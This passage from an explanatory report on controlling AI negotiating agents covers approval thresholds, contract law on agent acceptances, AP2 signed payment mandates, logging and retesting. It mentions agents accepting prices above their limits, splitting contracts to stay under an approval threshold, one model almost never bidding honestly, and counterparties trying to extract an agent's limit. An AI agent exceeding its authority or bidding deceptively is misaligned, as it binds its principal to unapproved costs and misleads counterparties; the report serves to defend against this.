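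Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (November 2026) applies the arbiter to a simulated hotel booking. This version restricts repeated negotiations for the same booking, so a buyer can't probe the hotel's limit with a series of bids. But a single successful offer is enough to reveal the floor for one night, which is probably a good guide to the floor for the next.

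Neither post reports tests of how well the arbiter performs, and Cognizant describes it as a minimum viable implementation. The arbiter considers only price, so in the running case it would ignore a contractor's error rate. Both sides also have to trust whoever runs it. With three contractors, code that runs a second-price auction would prevent the same mistakes by the models and remove the contractors' reason to exaggerate their costs.

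### Require approval above a threshold

A hard price ceiling doesn't stop an agent from making a poor deal within its authority. With a ceiling of 120, a price of 118 passes the check but leaves the buyer a gain of only 2. A run of deals just below the ceiling is the sign of this failure. Requiring a person to approve any price above a lower threshold catches such deals before they become binding.

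The buyer can set the threshold by estimating how often a person will have to review a deal. If the contractors in a first-price auction follow their best strategy, the winning bid is above 60 in 22% of auctions, above 80 in 2.7% and above 90 in 0.3%. With a threshold of 60, a person would have to review more than one deal in five and might start approving them without reading. Almost every request would deserve attention if the threshold were 90. If requests suddenly became common, the buyer should suspect collusion, a leaked limit or a change in its own agent.

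The threshold should apply to the agent's total spending as well, or an agent could split a job costing 120 into two contracts for 60. The person also needs to see the competing proposals directly from the log, because a summary by the agent might repeat a contractor's false claims. The proposal has to stay open long enough for the person to approve it, and the agent's deadline has to allow for the wait.

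### When an acceptance binds the principal

Approval has to come before the agent accepts, because the principal may be unable to withdraw afterwards. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

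A company that sets up an agent and sends it to negotiate would probably find it hard to deny that the agent's actions were its own. Neither act gives a general exemption for a price above a private limit that the other side never saw. The buyer in the running case should therefore plan on having to pay 125 if its agent accepts that price, and get legal advice for the countries where it trades. PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators whose supplier contracts are binding.

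The buyer can reduce the risk by stating in its call for proposals that an acceptance is valid only with an approval code, which the buyer's own software adds after the checks. A contractor that receives an acceptance without the code then has notice that the agent lacked authority. The buyer can require the code for every acceptance to avoid revealing its threshold of 90.

### Sign the authority to pay

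A signed mandate lets the other side check an agent's authority for itself. Google announced the best-known design, the payment protocol AP2, in September 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. Google donated the protocol that month to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. According to Lumar's *AP2*, adoption was at the early pilot stage in late July 2026.

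AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two documents. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers the payment for it. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign both. If the user is absent, the process has more steps:

1. The user reads the limits on a trusted screen, which must not rely on a language model, and signs "open" mandates. These contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
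2. The agent chooses a purchase, and the merchant sends a signed record of the items and price.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates that refer to this exact record.
4. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the user's limits, and the payment provider checks the payment mandate. Both must do so in ordinary code.
5. Each returns a signed receipt, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

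An agent that agrees to 125 under a signed limit of 120 should therefore fail at the fourth step. This blocks the payment, but the company might still owe the money if the agents had already formed a contract in their earlier messages, so the buyer still needs its own check before acceptance.

The limits can also reveal the most the buyer would pay. Under AP2, agents are supposed to disclose only the limits that a verifier needs, but a merchant that checks a price limit has to see it. The price of the current job is fixed by then, but the merchant could use the limit in the next negotiation. A company that buys repeatedly should put the price limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment provider, or sign a limit lower than the most it would pay.

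AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected, which addresses the risk of buying twice. It does not cover, among other things, negotiation, how one agent passes a mandate to another, or how disputes are settled.

### Keep a log

Without a good log, a principal can see that it lost money but can't find out why, or prove what the other side promised. A good log includes the transcript of each negotiation and the agents' values. Albayaydh and Zhao had transcripts of the two agreements that their program missed, but they hadn't recorded the agents' values in those trials, so they couldn't calculate how good the agreements were. For the three-party task, they had no transcripts and had to guess the causes of failure from their code.

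The buyer should store each message with its time, the result of every check, any approval, and the rule that chose the winner. To repeat a negotiation that went wrong, it also needs the exact prompt, the model's version and its settings. It should keep the ceiling in force at the time in a separate file that neither the agent nor the contractors can read. If both sides keep signed copies of the final terms, it is harder for either to change the record later.

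### Test again when the model changes

A new model can change how an agent bargains even if the prompt, rules and checks stay the same. The two models in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction came from the same company and reached the same outcomes, but one bid honestly every time and the other almost never did. A company that switched between them and monitored only who won would not have noticed the change until a closer rival appeared.

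A change of settings can matter as much as a change of model. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, turning off reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's rate of selling below cost from 3.9% to 38.3%. With five more varied buyers, its rate without reasoning rose further to 45.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell by more than half. The principal should therefore repeat its tests when it changes the model, settings, prompt or protocol, or when it faces a different kind of counterparty.

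The tests should include negotiations in which no deal is possible, prices in misleading units, attempts to extract the agent's limit, and short deadlines. They should compare each bid with the best bid for the agent's true value, because a bad bid can still produce the correct outcome. It also helps to run the tests in a simulation with the external checks switched off, to measure how often the model would exceed its limits without them.

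A clean test result is stronger evidence when it covers more negotiations. If an agent breaks no limit in 30 negotiations, its true violation rate could still be almost 10%. After 300 negotiations without a violation, the principal can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.
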